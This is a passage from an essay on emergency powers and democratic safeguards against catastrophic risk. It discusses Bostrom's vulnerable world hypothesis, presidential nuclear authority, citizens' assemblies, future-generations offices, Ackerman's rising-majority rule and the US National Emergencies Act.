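Epistemic democrats, who think that democracy makes good decisions, reply that a group can judge better than its individual members. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. But if each voter has a 45 per cent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time.

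Porter and Gibbons think that voters are probably right less than half the time about existential risk, and that they don't judge independently. They don't measure voters' accuracy, and doing so would seem to require knowing the right answers. Experts who trained together and read each other's work don't judge independently either. Porter and Gibbons are more persuasive when they point out that elections rarely offer voters any policy on existential risk to vote for.

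Porter and Gibbons also consider whether reform could fix democracy's faults. The proposals include constitutional protection for future generations, an ombudsman to enforce it, quotas for young legislators, extra weight for young people's votes, and legislative chambers chosen by lot or charged with representing the future. They worry that a constitution that favoured the future might only replace ignorant short-term thinking with ignorant long-term thinking. They think chambers chosen by lot are more promising, since members could hear experts and deliberate, but suspect that screening out the least informed people might work better still.

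This holds reformed democracies to a much higher standard than their rivals, since a reformed democracy must always minimise existential risk, while it is enough that a non-democratic system might do better. If we asked instead which changes were likely to help and easy to abandon if they didn't, the democratic reforms would have an obvious advantage.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Physicists would have drawn one if they had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

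Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of inventions will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers disasters that humanity could survive. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true.

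Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them tried once to destroy a city, a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of the attempts would still let eight cities be destroyed. Bostrom therefore turns to monitoring everyone. Domestic surveillance would not stop states from attacking one another, so he adds a global authority that could compel them to cooperate.

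The argument for building a worldwide surveillance system in advance is that it would take years to build, and a threat could emerge much faster. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have only days or hours to respond. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is itself a risk, and proposes designing the system so that it works only if several independent parties consent.

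Such a system might respond faster than any legislature, but it would be hard to reverse, because a later government could switch on any part of it that an earlier one had left unused. Its authority is also doubtful. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on everyone else, though he does not claim this would be desirable overall.

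*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that technology can also supply antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment might counter an engineered virus without anyone watching every laboratory. It also points out that governments with the power to solve a problem often make it worse, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels. The second point is good, because nothing in Bostrom's proposal ensures that a world authority would use its power well. The argument about antidotes is weaker, because a dangerous invention may have no antidote, or nobody may find it in time.

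Other critics ask who would act in humanity's name. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that protecting humanity could become the work of "a global security elite" and reinforce international hierarchies. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. If governments treat every risk as a threat, exceptional measures have no natural limit. Hobson and Corry don't explain how to stop a person from releasing a homemade pathogen, but they identify a real problem with letting the strongest states decide what humanity needs.

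Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism drives some of its victims to want mass destruction. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel illustrates the effect but isn't evidence for it. Still, even a modest effect would matter. If oppression raised the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 80,000, equally effective policing would let 80 cities be destroyed instead of eight.

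Ćirković also recommends mapping possible technologies in advance, to find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. A detailed map might help attackers too, so someone would have to decide who could read it. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Legislatures could adopt these by ordinary law and repeal them if they proved useless.

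### Who may launch nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the cabinet has to agree. This rule began as a way to control the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his approval, and in 1948 his government formally reserved the decision for the president.

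Long-range missiles then gave the arrangement a new justification. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps 15 minutes or less. After officers had detected the attack and briefed the president, only a few minutes might remain to launch America's land-based missiles before they were destroyed.

But this reasoning applies only to a response to an incoming attack. A president considering using nuclear weapons first would often have hours or days to consult others, yet has sole authority over that decision too. Even a response need not always be so fast, because submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later. The deadline of minutes exists largely because the United States has chosen to keep vulnerable missiles on land and to be ready to launch them on warning. Waiting also gives officers time to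 detect a false alarm. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and officers needed several minutes to establish that it was false.

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed decisions about nuclear weapons to "guardians", Plato's term for rulers with superior knowledge. Dahl accepted that most citizens knew too little to supervise nuclear policy, but he denied that technical experts had any special ability to judge how many lives a country should risk, or for what purpose.

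The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that countries must eliminate them. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs many soldiers, who can refuse to fight. A president with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people without the consent of either. Defenders of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons reply that it makes deterrence credible, since an enemy who expected Congress to hesitate might attack. Their case is strong for retaliation against a surprise attack. For first use, it rests mainly on reassuring allies, who may want the United States to threaten a nuclear response to a conventional invasion.

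Reformers have tried to separate the decision to use nuclear weapons first from the decision to retaliate. In 2016 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to prohibit a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They have reintroduced it several times, but Congress has never passed it. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defence confirm that a first-use order was authentic and the attorney general confirm that it was legal. This would be quicker than a vote in Congress, but the president can dismiss both officials. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and Tom Collina recommended ending the president's sole authority over first use and retiring the land-based missiles. Retiring the missiles would also remove much of the time pressure.

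The U.S. president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is reversible in principle, but it has lasted for about eighty years. It grew out of presidential orders and the president's role as commander-in-chief, and Congress never held a clear vote on whether one person should have it. The authority remained after the end of the Cold War, which had seemed to require it.

### Citizens' assemblies

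In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl later proposed giving ordinary people a better-informed say through a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens chosen by lot, who would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. Many governments have since tried smaller versions, usually called citizens' assemblies. Sources disagree about whether rule by lot is democratic, partly because they use the word differently. Porter and Gibbons classify it as non-democratic because it does without equal votes, but ZNetwork regards it as closer to the original democracy of ancient Athens than modern elections are.

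After the protests against the fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron called a climate convention of 150 French people chosen by lot. They first met in October 2019 and were asked to find fair ways to cut France's emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. In June 2020 they submitted 149 proposals. Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He soon rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit, which most people opposed in polls.

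The government and parliament weakened many of the convention's other proposals. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours. The Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban affected only three routes when it took effect. A plan to put environmental protection in the first article of the constitution failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on its wording. When the convention's members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

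The convention took almost nine months, including a delay caused by Covid-19, and the main law took another fourteen. Its advantage was that it could recommend measures that elected politicians had avoided, though it did not propose reviving the carbon tax increases that had started the protests. ZNetwork thinks the convention had more influence than Britain's 2020 climate assembly, whose conclusions were only recommendations, but it wants future assemblies to make binding decisions, as juries do.

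Mittiga also wants climate assemblies with legal authority, ideally chosen by lot. He expects that it will take mass protest and civil disobedience to make governments act or hand over power. He argues that assemblies would be more democratic than the present system because fossil-fuel interests have captured Western governments. But he accepts that assemblies might also restrict property and privileges in ways that some people would call authoritarian. He writes that the best hope may be a politics "at once, more democratic and more authoritarian".

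Selection by lot makes capture by lobbyists harder, since they cannot know years in advance who will be chosen. But a group of 150 can differ from the public by chance. If 45 per cent of a country supports a measure, a random group of 150 has about a 9 per cent chance of having a majority in favour before anyone has deliberated. The people who accept an invitation to spend months on climate policy may also differ from those who refuse.

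The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). If a randomly selected assembly makes binding decisions, everyone else must obey people they did not choose, cannot remove, and did not deliberate with. Learning that the assembly's members changed their minds does not give other citizens a reason to change theirs. The comparison with juries doesn't fully answer this objection, because a jury applies existing law to a single case and a court can hear an appeal.

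Ireland combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair began discussing abortion in November 2016 and recommended ending the constitutional ban. A parliamentary committee then examined the issue, and in May 2018 voters approved the change by 66 per cent to 34. The process took about eighteen months, far too long for an emergency, but it let all adult citizens accept or reject the result. An assembly whose authority came from protesters forcing a government to give way would lack voters' consent, however well it deliberated.

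### Offices for future generations

Other reforms are meant to represent people not yet born. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the needs of future generations, and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them and review their work. A body must publish its response to the commissioner's recommendations and explain any refusal, but the commissioner can't overrule it.

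The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan for a new motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019 the Welsh government rejected the plan because of the cost and the environmental damage. Howe may have influenced the decision, but nobody can tell how much. The law is hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it against the closure of a school, a judge described the law's main duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

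Stronger offices have not lasted. In 2001 Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could in practice delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate complaints and intervene in court cases. Under Orbán's new constitution, the office became a deputy's post with weaker powers in 2012. These few cases suggest that such an office may survive only while it does little to obstruct the politicians who can abolish it. Reformers could protect it from abolition, but that would take power away from current voters.

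Lord Sumption told IAI that there is a moral obligation to consider future generations, but he considers a binding legal duty dangerous because it would leave judges to decide what those generations need. He also doubts that anyone can foresee people's interests more than a generation or two ahead. Germany's experience is less alarming than he suggests. In 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. The judges did not write a new climate plan, and parliament approved stricter targets about two months after the court published its decision. But the judges did force an elected parliament to reconsider, which is the kind of influence Sumption objects to.

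In *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022), Barrett and Schmidt argue that concern for the distant future gives a firmer reason to reshape institutions than to change individual behavior. The best-known set of proposals comes from the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), they recommend government research bodies that study the future, and "posterity impact assessments" that would estimate a policy's effects on later generations. They also propose futures assemblies, in which citizens would deliberate on behalf of people not yet born, and a legislative house to represent future generations.

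The research bodies and assessments would help governments notice slow dangers in time to legislate normally. A parliament could create them by ordinary law and abolish them if they proved useless. But they would rarely speed up individual decisions, and a badly designed assessment could delay a solar farm as easily as a coal mine.

A legislative chamber for future generations would be a much bigger change. If it could block bills, it might stop a reckless project, but it could also delay the response to a new virus. Present voters would have to consent to giving up some power for people who cannot confirm that the chamber represents them well. A country could start with an advisory assembly for a fixed term and require it to publish its forecasts. Voters could then compare those forecasts with what happened before deciding whether to give the assembly any power.

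## Emergency rules written in advance

A country can prepare to act faster in an emergency without changing how it governs itself the rest of the time. Its lawmakers can decide in calm times who may act first, for how long, and who can stop them. In a passage that Michael Ignatieff quotes in *The Ethics of Emergency*, Niccolò Machiavelli wrote that a republic needs "a remedy for every emergency and fixed rules for applying it". He accepted that a leader who breaks the law in a crisis may do some good, but warned that later leaders will use the precedent for worse purposes.

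Other writers doubt that lawmakers can foresee enough to write such rules. They would let leaders break the law and answer for it afterwards.

### Breaking the law and answering for it

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that legislators cannot foresee everything, so the executive must be free to act until they can meet. Sometimes it must even act against the law, for example by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke called this power prerogative, "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". If people thought a ruler had misused it, no judge on earth could settle the dispute, and they could only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant revolt. He also warned that people let good rulers do as they like, and that worse successors then claim the same freedom.

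In *Chaos and Rules*, Oren Gross (2003) proposed a less drastic way to hold leaders to account. An official who breaks the law to protect the public must admit it openly. The public, directly or through the legislature, then decides whether to ratify the act or punish it. In Gross's hardest example, the police are holding a woman who has hidden a bomb that could kill thousands. Gross would keep an absolute legal ban on torture, but expects the police to torture her anyway, and wants them to admit it and risk punishment. The law stays as strict as before, and the risk of punishment discourages officials from breaking it lightly.

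American history offers partial examples. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams told captains to seize ships leaving those ports too. Captain George Little obeyed and captured a Danish ship. In 1804 the Supreme Court ruled that the president's order did not make the capture lawful, so Little had to pay damages, and Congress later reimbursed him. But Little was following orders and had not openly chosen to break the law. Thomas Jefferson came closer to Gross's model in 1803. He believed buying Louisiana was "an act beyond the Constitution" which Congress should ratify, but he said so in a private letter.

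In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman objected that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more panic to win approval, and end up ruling arbitrarily. Gross's model also depends on a public that is free to say no. An official who breaks the law to jail the opposition or cancel an election has silenced some of the people who should judge that act.

### Constitutional dictatorship

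The political scientist Clinton Rossiter wanted the law to authorise strong emergency government and set its limits. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he studied ancient Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that democracies in grave danger need to concentrate power temporarily. He listed eleven conditions for doing so safely. Among them, whoever will hold the power should not decide whether the emergency begins or when it ends. The law should specify from the start how emergency government will end, and no measure should be permanent. Afterwards, the country should return as fully as possible to its earlier form of government.

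Rome met the first of these conditions, because a consul normally named someone else as dictator. Ackerman thought it would be foolish to copy this today, since no country would want to replace a leader like Winston Churchill when the danger was greatest. Rossiter's conditions are sensible, but they are hard to enforce against a leader who ignores them. Rossiter expected that emergency powers might become the rule in the atomic age. If he was right, a country might never fully return to normal government.

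### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted to let the government detain suspected terrorists for a short time without the usual evidence, but to make this power steadily harder to keep. The executive could declare an emergency only after an actual attack. It could then act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or for up to two weeks if not. After that, the emergency would end unless a majority of legislators approved it for another two or three months. Each later renewal would last two months and need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80.

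Suppose terrorists attack on 1 March, the president declares an emergency that day, and a legislature of 100 members is in session. In the table, the first approval lasts two months and every member votes.

| Date | Share needed to continue | Votes needed | "No" votes that end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Majority | 51 | 50 |
| 8 May | 60% | 60 | 41 |
| 8 July | 70% | 70 | 31 |
| 8 September, then every two months | 80% | 80 | 21 |

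Ackerman doubted that any modern legislature would keep voting by 80 per cent to renew an emergency unless terrorists kept striking. He expected presidents to use their powers more carefully from the start, because they would soon need their opponents' votes. The government could not evade the rule by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another the next day, because the share of votes needed for a new emergency would start at the level the old one had reached and fall by one step every two months.

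Under Ackerman's proposal, opposition parties would hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all the government's documents. The government could not censor anyone, and would have to compensate innocent people it had detained. Ackerman thought the legislature might be allowed to postpone an election once, for six months, if 80 per cent of its members agreed.

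Requiring rising majorities could have shortened Hungary's state of danger, but Orbán's party could have got around the rule. The last extension, in October 2025, won 69.4 per cent of the vote, just short of a 70 per cent threshold. With only its own two-thirds of the seats, the party could have extended the emergency declared in May 2022 no further than the end of September that year. The emergency actually lasted almost four years. But the party could have waited two months for the threshold to fall to 60 per cent and then declared another emergency. It also had enough votes to amend the constitution and abolish the rule.

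Ackerman's plan for the United States has a similar weakness. He accepted that it had no chance as a constitutional amendment and proposed an ordinary statute instead. A later Congress could repeal that statute by simple majorities with the president's signature, and would be most tempted to do so just after an attack. This is one reason to agree with Adrian Vermeule, who considers the plan self-defeating in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011).

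Supermajority rules would also do little to protect minorities with few allies when nearly everyone shares the same fear. Ackerman pointed out that 115 members of the House had voted with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 per cent of the issues it scored in 2001 and 2002, more than the 88 needed to block an 80 per cent vote. But in March 1942 both houses of Congress passed the law that enforced the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast without a recorded vote against it.

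Someone who fears a real catastrophe will have the opposite worry, that 21 members out of 100 could end emergency powers that are still needed or demand unrelated favours for their votes. Ackerman answers that repeated attacks would keep support high. He also limited the proposal to terrorism, which he did not think threatened the existence of Western democracies. He wrote that giving the executive a free hand might be a plausible response in a true struggle for survival.

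### Choices in real constitutions

About 90 per cent of constitutions contain emergency rules. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports how common some of the main provisions were in 2017.

| Choice | Share of constitutions |
|---|---|
| Who declares | The head of state in 81%, the whole cabinet in about 10% |
| Who consents | Someone else must approve in 56% |
| On what grounds | War in 49%, internal security in 39%, natural disaster in 38%, economic emergency in 8% |
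| What may be suspended | At least some basic rights in 69% |
| What stays in place | A ban on dissolving the legislature in 15% |
| How the powers end | A time limit that only the legislature can extend in 36% |

The share of constitutions that limit how long an emergency can last and require the legislature's approval to extend it has almost doubled since 1979. But the power to declare an emergency has become more concentrated in the head of state, who held it under only 59 per cent of constitutions in 1950. The constitutions of democracies and autocracies give executives equally strong emergency powers, averaging 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference between them must lie mostly in whether anyone enforces the limits.

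Requiring the legislature's consent makes abuse harder, but the legislature may be unable to meet during an attack. Germany has therefore created a committee of members from both chambers that can act in parliament's place. Other countries vary the rules with the danger. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, an emergency expires unless parliament renews it every 30 days for a threat to public order, every 90 days for a natural disaster and every 120 days for a war. Canada first used the act in February 2022, against truck drivers who had blockaded Ottawa. The government gave up the emergency powers after nine days, while the Senate was still debating them. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government had been wrong to invoke the act.

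Rules about how an emergency ends can be too rigid. Poland's constitution limits one kind of emergency to 90 days with a single extension of 60, even if the danger continues. Ackerman warned that governments would be tempted to act unlawfully under such a rule. Poland also bars elections during an emergency and for 90 days afterwards, so that no government can exploit public fear at the polls. In spring 2020 the Polish government, which wanted to hold a presidential election in May, declined to declare an emergency and imposed its Covid-19 restrictions under ordinary statutes.

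South Africa's constitution was the first to contain the kind of rule Ackerman recommends. A simple majority can approve the first extension of an emergency, but every later one needs 60 per cent. During Covid-19 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament. Strict constitutional limits achieve little if a government can get similar powers from a statute with weaker limits.

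### The National Emergencies Act

By the 1970s Congress had passed 470 statutes giving presidents extra powers in a national emergency, and emergencies declared decades earlier were still in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set three limits on future emergencies. An emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Each house of Congress had to meet every six months to consider ending it. Most importantly, Congress could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but not the president's signature.

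The Supreme Court removed the third limit in a case that did not involve emergencies. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a student whom the House of Representatives had voted to deport. The court ruled that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by such a vote, and must pass a bill and send it to the president. The ruling also invalidated the kind of resolution Congress had relied on in the National Emergencies Act. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

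If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes used to take 218 representatives and 51 senators. It now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, whereas under Ackerman's rule 21 senators could eventually end one.

The change kept Trump's border emergency in force. Weitzman (2021) cites polls taken just after he declared it in February 2019, including one in which 55 per cent of Americans disapproved and 37 per cent approved. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended it under the original act. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him, and the emergency lasted until President Biden took office in 2021.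 Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because Biden signed the resolution despite opposing it.

The other two limits were weak from the start. Ackerman found that by 2004 neither house had met to consider ending an emergency, although the act requires both to do so every six months, and that courts would not enforce the requirement. To renew an emergency each year, a president need only publish a notice and inform Congress. The emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 was still in force 45 years later. The number of emergencies in force rose from 31 in early 2019 to more than 40 by 2024, and Trump declared several more in 2025. Most of them impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, so the total exaggerates their effect on Americans' rights. But presidents can easily become used to powers that they can renew by publishing a notice.

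Congress could repair the act by making emergencies expire unless it votes to continue them. Two bills, the REPUBLIC Act and the ARTICLE ONE Act, would set the limit at 30 days. Opponents would no longer need enough votes to override a veto, because an emergency would lapse if either house declined to approve it. Both bills passed committees in the 2023–2024 Congress, but neither became law.

### The emergency tariffs

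On 1 February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and extended tariffs to almost every trading partner. The tariffs peaked at 145 per cent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. Trump was the first president to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency.

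A legislature that supports the president can suspend its own safeguards on emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines that let opponents force a vote on ending an emergency. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward those deadlines, which prevented a vote on the emergencies behind the first tariffs.

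In 2025 lower courts ruled that the act did not authorise the tariffs, but paused their rulings while the government appealed (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three on 20 February 2026, more than a year after Trump announced the first ones.

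The court ruled on what the president could do in an emergency, and the majority held that "regulate" does not include taxing. The court did not decide whether trade deficits that had lasted about fifty years were an emergency. Trump could therefore keep the emergencies in place. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that he signed a new order dropping tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but keeping the underlying emergency in force.

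Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive action of great economic or political importance. Judges who take this view would probably be reluctant to let a president regulate a new technology under an old emergency law. Supporters of emergency powers over AI therefore have another reason to ask Congress for them in advance.

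### Emergency powers for good

Emergency powers usually serve to return a country to how it was before the emergency. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, two law professors at Berkeley, argued in "Emergency Powers for Good" that governments may sometimes use them for lasting reform. They wrote that this can be "the only viable way to break deadlock". The European Union, for example, used emergency powers to roughly double its budget and speed up its climate policy, with the support of all or nearly all of its 27 member states.

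Chachko and Linos propose a test that courts in stable democracies could apply to emergency measures, and their paper *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* restates it. A measure must have broad support across parties and institutions, and it must not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly. The government must also follow a clear procedure and set a time limit. These conditions would replace the usual requirement that an emergency measure be necessary and proportionate. Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student loans both fail the test. George W. Bush's rescue of the American car industry in 2008 passes because the leaders of both parties and President-elect Obama supported it.

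Chachko and Linos were responding to *Unlawful Actions for Good*, a critique by Schmidt and Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group that campaigns against the misuse of emergency powers. Schmidt and Kimbrell argue that fear can create a brief consensus for a reform that outlasts it. They also deny that the car rescue had broad support. Many Republicans opposed it, Congress had meant the money for financial institutions, and the Senate had just voted down a separate bill for the car makers. They say that if a measure really has cross-party support, Congress can pass it as a law.

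The votes in 2008 complicate this last point. The House had passed the bill by 237 votes to 170, and senators supported it by 52 to 35, but it failed because Senate rules required 60 votes to proceed. Bush was therefore overriding a blocking minority, which is easier to defend than overriding a majority. But this only partly helps Chachko and Linos, because their test requires broad consensus, and a bill that cannot win 60 per cent of the Senate hardly has that. A time limit also does not undo a lasting reform, since money already spent rarely comes back when the power expires.

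The test would permit little of what advocates of climate emergency want. The American parties are too divided over climate policy for cross-party support, and a fuel tax imposed by decree would probably fail the second condition unless the government compensated poorer households.

### Forecast dangers that last for decades

Ackerman insisted that emergency powers require an actual attack, because security services always report serious threats and keep their evidence secret. If a forecast were enough, he thought, a leader could nearly always find one. But waiting for an attack could be fatal with an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody can control. A legislature could instead choose a trigger that outsiders can check, such as laboratory proof that a new virus spreads between people, or a particular result in an independent test of an AI model. Such triggers would miss dangers nobody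 had foreseen. For those, the best substitute is probably Ackerman's proposal to give opposition legislators immediate access to the government's evidence, because they have a reason to look for weaknesses in it.

Gross's method works badly when officials act on forecasts, because Slate's paradox makes it hard for the public to judge an official who may have prevented a disaster. It works even worse over decades, because an exception that lasts twenty years becomes normal practice.

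Expiry dates and rising majorities for renewal remain useful because they work even when nobody knows when the danger will end. Ackerman's rule would probably end emergency powers over climate within about six months, and a climate campaigner might object that the danger would be as great as ever. But the minority could block only the emergency powers, not the policy. Six months is long enough for a legislature that supports the policy to pass it as an ordinary law, though this is harder in the United States, where 41 senators can block most ordinary bills too. If most legislators oppose the policy, the government should not be able to overrule them with emergency powers, which are meant to save time.

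Courts are better at enforcing limits on powers than at judging forecasts. The tariff case took a year even though the judges did not have to decide whether the emergency was real. If the law clearly banned censorship, jailing opponents and postponing elections indefinitely before an emergency began, judges could enforce those bans without deciding whether the forecast was right. The ban on indefinite postponement matters most when the danger is slow. Climate change will outlast every government now in office, so a government allowed to postpone elections until the danger had passed would never have to hold another.
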